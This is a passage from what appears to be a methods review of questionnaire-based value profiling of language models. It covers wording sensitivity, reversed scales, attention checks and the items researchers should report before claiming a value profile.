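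The same model's care score was almost a full point lower in Arabic. Attributing this gap to language or culture would require more evidence, because the paraphrased political questionnaires show that rewording the English version alone can create or remove such a gap.

Claims about differences between models are the weakest, because a wording can affect one model and not another, and the models' scores are often close. Meyer and colleagues showed that the choice of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items can create a profile by itself. A reported difference is more convincing if it is large and keeps its direction in every wording and with the scale reversed. Few comparisons of value profiles have met that standard.

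A claim that a model is close to the human average needs similar care. In the Norwegian data, the three models that failed the attention check all scored near the human means because they gave flat answers in the middle or upper part of the scale, where those means also lie. A profile is also no substitute for measuring behaviour, because the scores in the study by Jung and colleagues did not predict what models did in related tasks.

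### What a study should report

Current studies often support their reliability with evidence that has little to do with item wording. *GYROval* (2026), which introduces a test of cultural values, compares several earlier instruments. For a study of 30 models with the 57-item Schwartz Value Survey, it lists repeated trials and a correlation with persona-based measurements as the reliability evidence. For *Value Portrait*, it lists Cronbach's alpha and notes that the researchers averaged over six prompts, which combined three templates with two option orders. These precautions are useful, but researchers can take all of them and still use one wording per item.

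Before making a claim about a value profile, researchers should report the following:

- **The claim and the scores.** They should state whether the claim concerns a level, an order or a difference between models, and publish both raw and centred scores with the full prompt.
- **Several wordings of each item.** The report should include every version, how the researchers wrote it and why they rejected others. Human raters should judge whether the versions mean the same.
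- **An unchanged repeat and a changed meaning.** The repeat shows how much answers vary by chance. A version with a different meaning shows whether the model responds to the relevant words at all.
- **Reversed scales and attention items.** Researchers should give the results for each model, because an average can hide one that answers by position.
- **The presentation of the items.** A model may answer differently when it receives the whole questionnaire at once. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares models' answers when the questionnaire comes in one call with their answers when it is split across several.
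- **Missing answers.** A study should show which models refused which items, and whether excluding those models changed the result.
- **The size and direction of each shift.** These should appear for every value and model, together with the number of pairs that changed order. A high correlation or alpha is not a substitute.
- **Evidence from outside the questionnaire.** Researchers need this if they claim that a profile describes what a model does. Human ratings should be part of it, because in the data from Contreras, self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models and only 0.18 with ratings by people.

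Writing equivalent versions of a question is the hardest part. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a survey question whose opening was incomplete without its answer options. Given only the opening, GPT-5.6 Sol misinterpreted the question and wrote five versions that didn't fit the options. When the prompt included the options, all five versions worked. The researchers also had a model check whether the original options still made sense as answers to each new version, which catches mismatches like these but not subtle changes in meaning.

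*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) used a list of forbidden changes to exclude paraphrases that altered the scope or strength of a statement, such as by replacing "citizens" with "everyone" or "should" with "necessary". The researchers applied the list before seeing any model results. Fixing the list in advance prevents researchers from discarding paraphrases because they produce inconvenient answers. They kept 89 of 108 pairs for the main analysis and also reported an analysis of all the pairs. They acknowledge that the list doesn't replace independent human judgements of equivalence.

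The extra model runs are practical. Four wordings of the 57 PVQ-RR items, with the scale in both directions and ten runs of each version, require 4,560 answers per model. Researchers could then report the order of two values only if the same value scores higher in every wording. In the example with benevolence at 5.0 and security at 4.5, a single plausible wording that raised security by 0.8 would leave their order undecided.
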